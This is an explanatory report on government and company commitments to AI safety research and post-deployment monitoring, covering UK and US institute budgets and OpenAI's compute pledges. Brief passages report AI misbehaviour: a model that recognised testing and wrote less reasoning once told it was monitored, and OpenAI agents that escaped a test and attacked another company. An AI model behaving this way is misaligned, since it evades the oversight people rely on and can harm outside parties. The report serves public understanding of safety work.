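# AI safety research funding and monitoring commitments by governments and companies

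## What counts as a commitment to AI safety research or monitoring?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or behavior their makers didn't intend. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence on how a system behaves once people use it, inside or outside the company that built it. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have promised to fund this research and carry out this monitoring, and a few places now legally require companies to report what goes wrong. A commitment is any such public promise, budget decision or legal duty. The value of these commitments ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, and is seldom clear from the announcement.

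The companies covered here are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing a state bill on such companies, identified them by the extraordinary amount of computing power they use. Few companies can afford that much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 specialists, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders can rarely repeat the work to check it.

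Governments usually act through an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and does or funds research on their risks. Official names vary, and Britain's has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. According to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, these bodies generally have no power to regulate, and the British one does not certify any model as safe. The European Union is a partial exception, because its safety unit is part of the office that applies the EU's AI Act.

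A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is the if-then commitment. For example, if a model gives real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security, restrict who can use the model and monitor that use in real time. Companies set different thresholds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, they typically state no numerical limit on risk.

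Britain set up a taskforce on large AI models in April 2023 and hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November. The United States announced its own AI safety institute the same month. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, and governments joined their institutes into a network. The EU's AI Act entered into force the same year. By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments' interest had shifted towards economic growth and national security. Later in 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, and California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier developers. Britain's institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended. OpenAI and Microsoft pledged support to it in February 2026. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic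 were involved in security incidents during testing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives these incidents as background to the British government's announcement of new safety funding that October. The chipmaker Nvidia made a pledge to British researchers the same month.

### Two meanings of "long-term"

People call safety research "long-term" in two senses. The first describes research whose subject is keeping systems more capable than today's safe, rather than fixing faults in a current product. OpenAI had this sense in mind when it gave money to the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company on backing research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

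The other sense of "long-term" is how long the support lasts. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* describes a pledge that runs for five years in equal annual parts. It supports work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and much of that work may concern agents already on sale. A one-year grant for a theorem about systems nobody has built would instead be short-term support for long-term research. It is clearer to use "long-term safety research" for the subject and "multi-year support" for the duration.

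### Why both are hard to secure

A company that pays for safety does not collect all of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a case in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with it over the access fee, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. The supplier's training helps every agency, but the supplier gains only through the fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the agencies. As an invented example, suppose extra training would save the agencies £10 million in total and the fees pass half of that back to the supplier. The supplier will then spend no more than £5 million on it, although anything up to £10 million would be worth spending.

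This result is narrower than "the market neglects safety", because competing agencies in the same model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes.

For graver harms, the argument is that many fall on people who neither bought nor sold the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company has less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Companies also have less reason to fund research, because its costs come up front and rivals can use a published method without having paid to develop it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes from this that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied and that public grants remain essential. The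 paper presents this as a strong suspicion based on the general economics of research and does not measure the shortfall.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rank research areas in AI reliability and security, and the results give some idea of where public money matters most. It counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. Some areas, including the security of the AI supply chain, scored high on importance but low on tractability. These may need large investments over many years, of the kind governments usually make.

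Governments, though, budget by the year. According to a US Congressional Budget Office guide to budget terms, Congress funds discretionary programmes, those that depend on its regular spending bills, usually with a set amount for one fiscal year. A five-year research programme funded this way needs Congress to approve its money five times. Congress can also rescind, or cancel, money that an agency has not yet committed. Kore and Dhawan report worries about lasting funding, particularly at smaller countries' institutes, and all of these bodies compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

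Frontier developers have money, but they also face competition. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back, a competitor can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. She says OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reflects this problem, with a clause under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

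A company has a limited amount of computing power at any moment, so giving more to safety research leaves less for other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the model, taking computing power from customers worsens their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which is worse for future customers but gives safety researchers more time.

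### From promise to result

A promise of funding goes through four stages before it produces results: someone announces a sum, someone with legal authority provides it, an agency or company spends it, and researchers or monitoring staff use it to do the work.

Funding announcements are easy to make, come early and can include existing money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) appeared four days before the Budget it described. The trade association techUK reviewed the same Budget in *Budget Bytes* (2026) and found new funds for AI security but existing funds, repackaged, for quantum technology.

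In the United States, funding a federal programme usually takes two laws. An authorisation permits the programme and may name a sum, and an appropriation supplies the money. A headline that Congress has "authorised" millions for AI safety can therefore be true even if the programme has no budget. Once it has an appropriation, the agency signs a legally binding commitment such as a contract, which the Congressional Budget Office calls an obligation. It pays the cash later, as an outlay. Any funds the agency has not obligated by the deadline lapse. A company's pledge does not go through a legislature, and the nearest equivalent to an appropriation is a signed grant agreement.

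The last stage has no accounting term, and public accounts rarely show it. In an invented example covering all four stages, a government announces £100 million over four years for a safety programme. The legislature provides £50 million for the first two years, and after an election nobody asks for the rest. The agency hires slowly, spends £35 million before the deadline and loses the other £15 million. Of the money spent, £10 million goes on offices and on servers that mostly stand idle, which leaves £25 million for experiments and for people who review monitoring data. A minister can still accurately cite the £100 million announced, while an auditor will cite the £35 million spent.

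### Cash, computing power and people

Donors can support safety work with cash or with in-kind contributions, which include computing power, staff time and model credits (prepaid use of a company's AI models). Many commitments combine the two. For example, the Alignment Project offers researchers grants, access to computing power and mentoring by scientists at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

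Cash can buy any of the other kinds of support and can also pay salaries, which model credits cannot. HM Treasury put £100 million towards a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in model credits. Two-thirds of the combined £300 million is therefore a ceiling on how much the laboratory may use the two companies' products, presumably at the companies' own prices. Supplying the credits may cost the companies much less than the face value.

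Within a company, the equivalent measure is the compute share, the fraction of its computing power that goes to safety work. This fraction means little unless the company also states what total it applies to, because a fifth of the machines it owns today is a much smaller commitment than a fifth of all the machines it will ever run.

Contributions to joint funds can be counted twice. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), gives a total for the Alignment Project that includes OpenAI's grant. A reader who counts that total as government funding and the grant as a company pledge will count the grant twice.

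### Promise, contract and duty

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no authority can enforce as such. The standard example is developers' agreement at Seoul to publish frameworks. A company that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation but face few other consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

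A contract binds the parties that sign it. A university can hold a funder to a grant agreement, and a cloud company must deliver computing time it has sold, but members of the public normally cannot enforce either agreement.

A statutory duty is an obligation set by law, with a penalty for breach. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The state's Attorney General enforces the law through a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In the EU, the AI Act places obligations on the makers of general-purpose models, and companies may sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet them.

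A commitment can be legally binding without being ambitious. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it works mainly through transparency. The law also doesn't require developers to fund safety research, so company funding for it depends on promises and contracts, while some of their monitoring and reporting is now required by law.

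### Why research and monitoring need each other

Monitoring staff can look only for what they know how to recognise, and monitoring methods are unsettled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes quickly. Rodriguez describes a 2026 case in which researchers testing Astra, an OpenAI model, found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. The researchers also tried reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, but the model wrote much less there once they told it that someone was reading. A law can require a company to monitor such a model and report what it finds, but someone still has to develop a monitoring method that works.

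Safety research also depends on monitoring, because laboratory tests miss some failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models that had tested well still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Frontier developers hold most records of real interactions. Without access to these records, outside researchers will tend to study failures they can produce in a laboratory, and grant money will go to that work.

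## How much have governments committed to safety research?

Among governments that publish figures, Britain has committed the most to AI safety research. Its AI Security Institute has almost six times the budget of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But the British figures are easy to overstate, because ministers tend to announce safety research together with cyber defence, biosecurity and help for industry.

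### Britain's institute

The institute began as a taskforce, which the government launched in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ministers meant the money to pay for safety work and to help Britain build and adopt large AI models. The taskforce became an institute later that year, and its reported budget has since settled at about £66 million a year.

Its next large commitment came in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's share was £240 million, out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The £2 billion also had to cover a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the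 institute's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, slightly less than the reported £66 million. The Spending Review therefore gave the institute some funding security for four years, but probably not enough money to expand.

In the October 2026 Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury did not state how many years this covers, although in the same release it specified three years for a £23 million grant to a new AI Economics Institute. The £120 million would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, raising the existing institute's annual budget by well over half, but only £20 million a year if spread over six.

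The Treasury also did not say how the institute will divide the £120 million among the uses it mentioned: research, tests of new AI systems and technical standards. Testing a model shortly before release is closer to inspecting a current product than to long-term safety research, though a good test can remain useful for later, more capable models. The £120 million is therefore best read as an upper limit on the institute's new money for long-term research.

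No statute guarantees the institute a budget. It is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, so ministers can enlarge, shrink or merge it without passing a law. Parliament approves the department's spending each year. A Spending Review figure is firmer than a press announcement because the Treasury has agreed it with the department, but a later government can revise it.

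### What the October 2026 package pays for

Press reports described the Budget's AI measures as a package of more than £600 million. The Treasury's release lists ten items with fixed sums, totalling £621 million. Only the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, 19 per cent of that, is clearly for AI safety research and testing.

Biosecurity gets more, at £165 million. Of this, £100 million is for the threat-detection laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic have offered model credits. The other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. This spending could limit the damage if someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, but the laboratory will apply AI to biology rather than study how to make AI itself safe.

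Another £130 million is for cyber defence. The National Cyber Shield, a planned network of AI agents that will defend British systems, will receive £60 million for its first phase. The National Cyber Security Centre had already announced the project in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The other £70 million will set up a centre that uses AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

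Industrial policy accounts for £138 million: £60 million to invest in British AI companies, £60 million for a scheme to buy research and development from them, and £18 million for a chip-design academy. The procurement scheme overlaps with safety because the government wants to buy products for AI security and assurance, as well as for health and social care. The Treasury did not say how much would go to each area. The remaining £68 million covers local AI partnerships, a prize for useful applications and the AI Economics Institute.

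After the Budget, the trade association techUK counted more than £700 million. It included a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund and put the procurement scheme at £80 million, which together explain most of the difference. The higher procurement figure is probably right for the final Budget, since Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives £140 million for Sovereign AI as a whole, the sum of techUK's figures for the investment fund and the procurement scheme. techUK grouped £415 million of the package under "AI security", but only £120 million of that (29 per cent) is for the institute.

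Professional Security also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This work is closer to post-deployment monitoring than anything else in the package. The unit is not among the items techUK lists.

### Grants for outside researchers

The AI Security Institute does much of its work in-house, but it also pays researchers elsewhere through the Alignment Project. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, its funds had grown to £27 million and it had chosen about 60 projects to fund.

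Britain pays for only part of this. The founding partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI later added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), so the British government and all the other funders together account for at most £21.4 million.

The institute chooses projects by open competition. It publishes an agenda of unsolved problems and invites proposals from universities, non-profit organisations and companies in Britain and abroad. Individual grants can reach £1 million. The agenda includes research on preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to, for example by having a second system check its actions. It also includes research on training systems that do not try to do harm. Some of the proposed research is mathematical, and some draws on fields such as economics and cognitive science. Most of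 it counts as long-term safety research.

Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to remove the need to trust a powerful AI system. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the setting in which the AI will work, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen there. The AI then proposes a plan, such as a schedule for the power stations, with a proof that the plan stays within those limits. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof and rejects the plan if the proof fails.

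The approach could in principle work however capable the AI becomes, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The main difficulty is making the mathematical model accurate, since a proof about an inaccurate model of the grid shows little about the real grid. It is also hard to see how anyone could write such a model for open-ended work such as advising patients.

ARIA's total budget is much larger, and most of it is unrelated to AI safety. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) reports a budget of at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, after an initial £800 million over five years.

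### CAISI's budget

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

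CAISI's regular funding has been $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 money came from a spending law that President Trump signed on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. Congress attached a statement to the law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, that directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI.

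Other accounts of the same year give higher figures. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Without the loan, the gap between CAISI and the British institute would be even wider.

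For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress to increase CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, gives the request as $27 million. NIST's request for AI rises by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million is for expanding CAISI and $0.947 million is for adjustments to existing budgets. Gates and Szakal appear to count the whole increase towards CAISI, while the committee appears to count only the $16.053 million.

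The request would pay for 34 new AI posts, even though the administration wanted to cut NIST's overall budget from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The administration wanted a larger CAISI, but not only for safety. According to Gates and Szakal, its purposes include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and helping American AI win markets abroad.

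Congress has not approved the increase. The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on 15 May. It would give NIST $1.3 billion, including $725.4 million for laboratory programmes, slightly less than the administration requested for them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate version, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and gives no separate figure for CAISI.

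Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law, signed on 2 September, funds the government until 11 December 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that the law funds military construction largely at the previous year's level. Stopgap laws usually fund other programmes the same way, so CAISI has probably started the year at a rate of about $10 million. In November, Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reported that Congress had not yet agreed on overall spending totals.

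### H.R. 9363 and the $100 million question

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a separate bill numbered H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law. Its draft of 16 June would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would also end the centre's legal basis five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, this would happen in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal year 2032, the last year of authorised funding.

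The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in late June, with amendments that add research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and assessments of AI systems that do AI research on their own. Both additions are close to long-term safety research. Most of the centre's other duties concern evaluation, security and standards.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks $20 million is far too little, and told a hearing in July that the need "will be closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed that amount in an amendment in June but withdrew it. FedScoop reports that he did so because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead cite a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Both explanations may be true. If the ceiling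 explains the figure, the $20 million reflects House procedure more than an estimate of what the work costs. The $20 million is also less than the $27 million or $28 million that the administration requested for 2027.

Obernolte has support from both parties. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, particularly to recruit experts who can earn much more in industry. The draft bill would let the centre pay up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal salary scales. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many experts as it needs.

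Other American agencies fund some related research. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, announced a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems with the donor Open Philanthropy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds military research. Its AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and its SABER programme tests how well battlefield AI withstands attack. Both programmes concern military reliability, and only part of their results would apply to general-purpose models.

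The NSF's total budget is uncertain too. The administration asked for $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027, a cut of nearly 55 per cent. The House bill contains $7.0 billion, 20 per cent less than the current level, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate committee proposes $8.8 billion. University researchers who work on AI safety compete for grants from that total, so a cut could hurt them even if Congress didn't intend to cut safety research.

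### Funding and influence

In 2026, CAISI gained political support for a larger budget but lost influence. In April, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

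The ban on publication seems inconsistent with the budget request. In April, the administration asked for $5 million for CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models. Two months later, it stopped CAISI from publishing them. More money would let CAISI carry out more evaluations, but outside researchers could learn little from them unless the results were published.

CAISI also played only a marginal role in the year's most important decisions about particular models. Transformer reports that when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the outcome depended mostly on a contest between senior officials, advisers and business leaders. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities of the model in question, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. CAISI kept testing models throughout,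 and Transformer credits it with some of the best technical staff in Washington, but neither the government nor the companies were required to act on its findings.

The British institute, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The safety information that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Money probably explains part of the difference, since the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The published information is weaker evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish. The Transformer article argues openly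 for a stronger CAISI, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work.

H.R. 9363 would solve some of these problems. The draft requires the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and it lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would make it harder to leave the centre out of a decision like the one on Mythos. Establishing the centre in law would also make it harder to abolish, which might help it recruit.

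The bill would change very little about publication. The director could publish an evaluation but would not have to, and could not release information from a company without its consent. Testing agreements would stay voluntary, and the draft expressly denies the director any power to regulate. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the draft protects a director from dismissal, so a future director could lose the job as quickly as Collin Burns did.

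Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress because most Democrats object to how far an earlier draft would have overridden state laws.

### Other governments

The European Union's AI Office supports research and enforces the AI Act. The European Commission pays the office's staff from a wider administrative budget, which makes the cost of its safety work difficult to isolate. But in 2025, the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in testing general-purpose models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. The money supports enforcement, but any new test methods could be useful to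 researchers elsewhere. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, also funds projects on trustworthy AI, which can include privacy and fairness as well as long-term safety.

Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, or C$10 million a year. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025, and its National AI Plan set aside A$29.9 million for it. In 2024, Singapore made an existing university centre its AI safety institute. The centre had received S$50 million in 2022 for research on digital trust, including privacy technology, so only part of that sum should be counted as AI safety funding.

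India's national AI programme devotes about 0.2 per cent of its budget to safety. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees over five years for the programme, the IndiaAI Mission, mostly for computing power, start-ups and other development. The part for safe and trusted AI was 204.6 million rupees. In January 2025 India announced a safety institute under this part of the mission, and it plans to share the work among universities and other partners.

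Separate AI safety budgets are hard to find for Japan, South Korea and China. Japan placed its AI safety institute within a public agency for information technology, and South Korea placed its institute within a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Both parent bodies have budgets that cover much more than AI safety. China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to other countries' institutes. The association, which appeared in early 2025, is a network of universities, research institutes and companies. Its members may spend a great deal on safety research or very little, but no figure is available.

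### The commitments compared

| Government and recipient | Amount | Period | Legal form and status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, taskforce on large AI models | £100 million | Initial funding | Government budget decision; only partly for safety | April 2023 |
| UK, AI Security Institute | £240 million | Probably 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Spending Review allocation | June 2025 |
| UK, AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Not stated | Budget decision | October 2026 |
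| UK and partners, Alignment Project | £27 million, up from £15 million | Varies by grant | Grants from a joint fund; includes money from companies and donors | July 2025 to February 2026 |
| UK, ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years | Research programme of a public agency | 2024 |
| US, CAISI | $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Appropriation | Latest law signed January 2026 |
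| US, CAISI | $27 million or $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Administration's request; not enacted | April 2026 |
| US, centre under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation bill; approved in committee | June 2026 |
| EU, AI Office | About €9 million | Length of contracts | Contracts for model testing | 2025 |
| Canada, AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | Federal budget | 2024 |
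| Australia, AI safety institute | A$29.9 million | From 2026 | Government budget decision | December 2025 |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Public research grant; only partly for AI safety | 2022 |
| India, safe and trusted AI | 204.6 million rupees | Five years | Cabinet-approved programme | March 2024 |
| Japan, South Korea and China | No separate figure readily available | – | Public bodies in Japan and South Korea; a network in China | 2024 to 2025 |

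## What have AI companies committed to safety research, and have they delivered it?

AI companies have promised fairly small sums to outside researchers, and those promises have led to grants. Their larger promises are for computing power and staff inside the company, and outsiders can rarely check whether the companies keep them. OpenAI made the most precise of these larger promises in 2023, but people familiar with the team it was meant for say the team never received its promised share of computing power.

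Assessing a promise requires knowing what the company offered, for how long, who could check, and what evidence there is that it delivered. Governments publish most of this information about their own commitments in budget documents. Companies publish little that is comparable, so much of the evidence comes from interviews with executives and from former staff.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI described this long-term safety research as additional to its work on making ChatGPT safer.

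The plan needed a great deal of computing power because the team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, then run it on a huge scale. Because people can't reliably judge the work of a system smarter than they are, other AI systems would help judge it during training. The team would search the trained system for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

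OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It did not say how much it had secured or how it would spread this over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever settled this. The promise could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the power "it has secured over the next four years", which could easily be read as a larger promise of a fifth of everything the company would have in that time.

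These readings diverge because AI companies add computing power quickly. The table shows a hypothetical company that starts with 100 units and doubles its capacity every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's whole capacity, for comparison | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 100% |
| A fifth of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
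| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of the original capacity, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the original capacity, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

Safety work would get 15 times as much under the most generous reading of the pledge as under the least generous. A company that left most of its contribution until the last year could meet the pledge with about 2 per cent of that year's capacity. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, so on that reading it still has time to meet the pledge.

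The Superalignment team lasted ten months. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never had close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed the team's budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. One source said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

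These sources were anonymous and were describing one team in the pledge's first year. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Sutskever's departure became public in the same week that Leike resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

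OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in public and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories of how to make future models safe. In August 2024, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company.

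The original announcement partly supports that answer, because it said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But Altman dropped the 2023 pledge's limit to computing power secured by July of that year, which on its face makes the promise bigger. He also widened its purpose from aligning superintelligent systems to safety in general, which could include work on current products that OpenAI had earlier counted separately. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it met either version. It very probably gave the Superalignment team much less than a reader of the announcement would have expected, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the other teams used.

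### The 5 to 10 per cent shift

OpenAI gave another figure in September 2026, after its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring.

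Chen's figure gives the increase in safety work's share of OpenAI's computing power, but not the total share. If safety work previously had 2 per cent, it now has between 7 and 12 per cent. If it had the 20 per cent that Altman promised in 2024, it now has between 25 and 30 per cent. The figure fits both cases, so it can't show whether OpenAI had kept its earlier promise.

Some of the shifted computing power, possibly a large part, goes to monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring would add about a fifth to the computing it already did. If the monitored work takes 40 per cent of the company's computing power, monitoring would use another 8 per cent, which could take up the whole shift and leave nothing for new research. The real split is unknown. Monitoring was badly needed, since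 OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring models in training. But it will continue only as long as the company keeps allocating computing power to it.

The timing may also have made the shift easier. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its frontier training while it moved resources towards safety. It paused training its latest models again in late September, a few days before Chen's interview appeared. A company that has paused a training run has spare chips, which it will find harder to give up once training resumes.

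news.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* relays a newspaper report that OpenAI also took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps. That is a very large reassignment, but fixing security gaps is mostly repair work on existing systems.

Researchers at OpenAI still depend on senior managers for computing power, as the Superalignment team did. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), they must apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said researchers outside its language model work often got none or too few. Chen replied that "long-term, foundational research" still received most of OpenAI's computing power. He used "long-term" to mean research beyond any single product and linked it to the company's plan for an automated AI researcher. Such research may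 make models more capable without making them safer, so his answer doesn't show how much computing power goes to long-term safety research.

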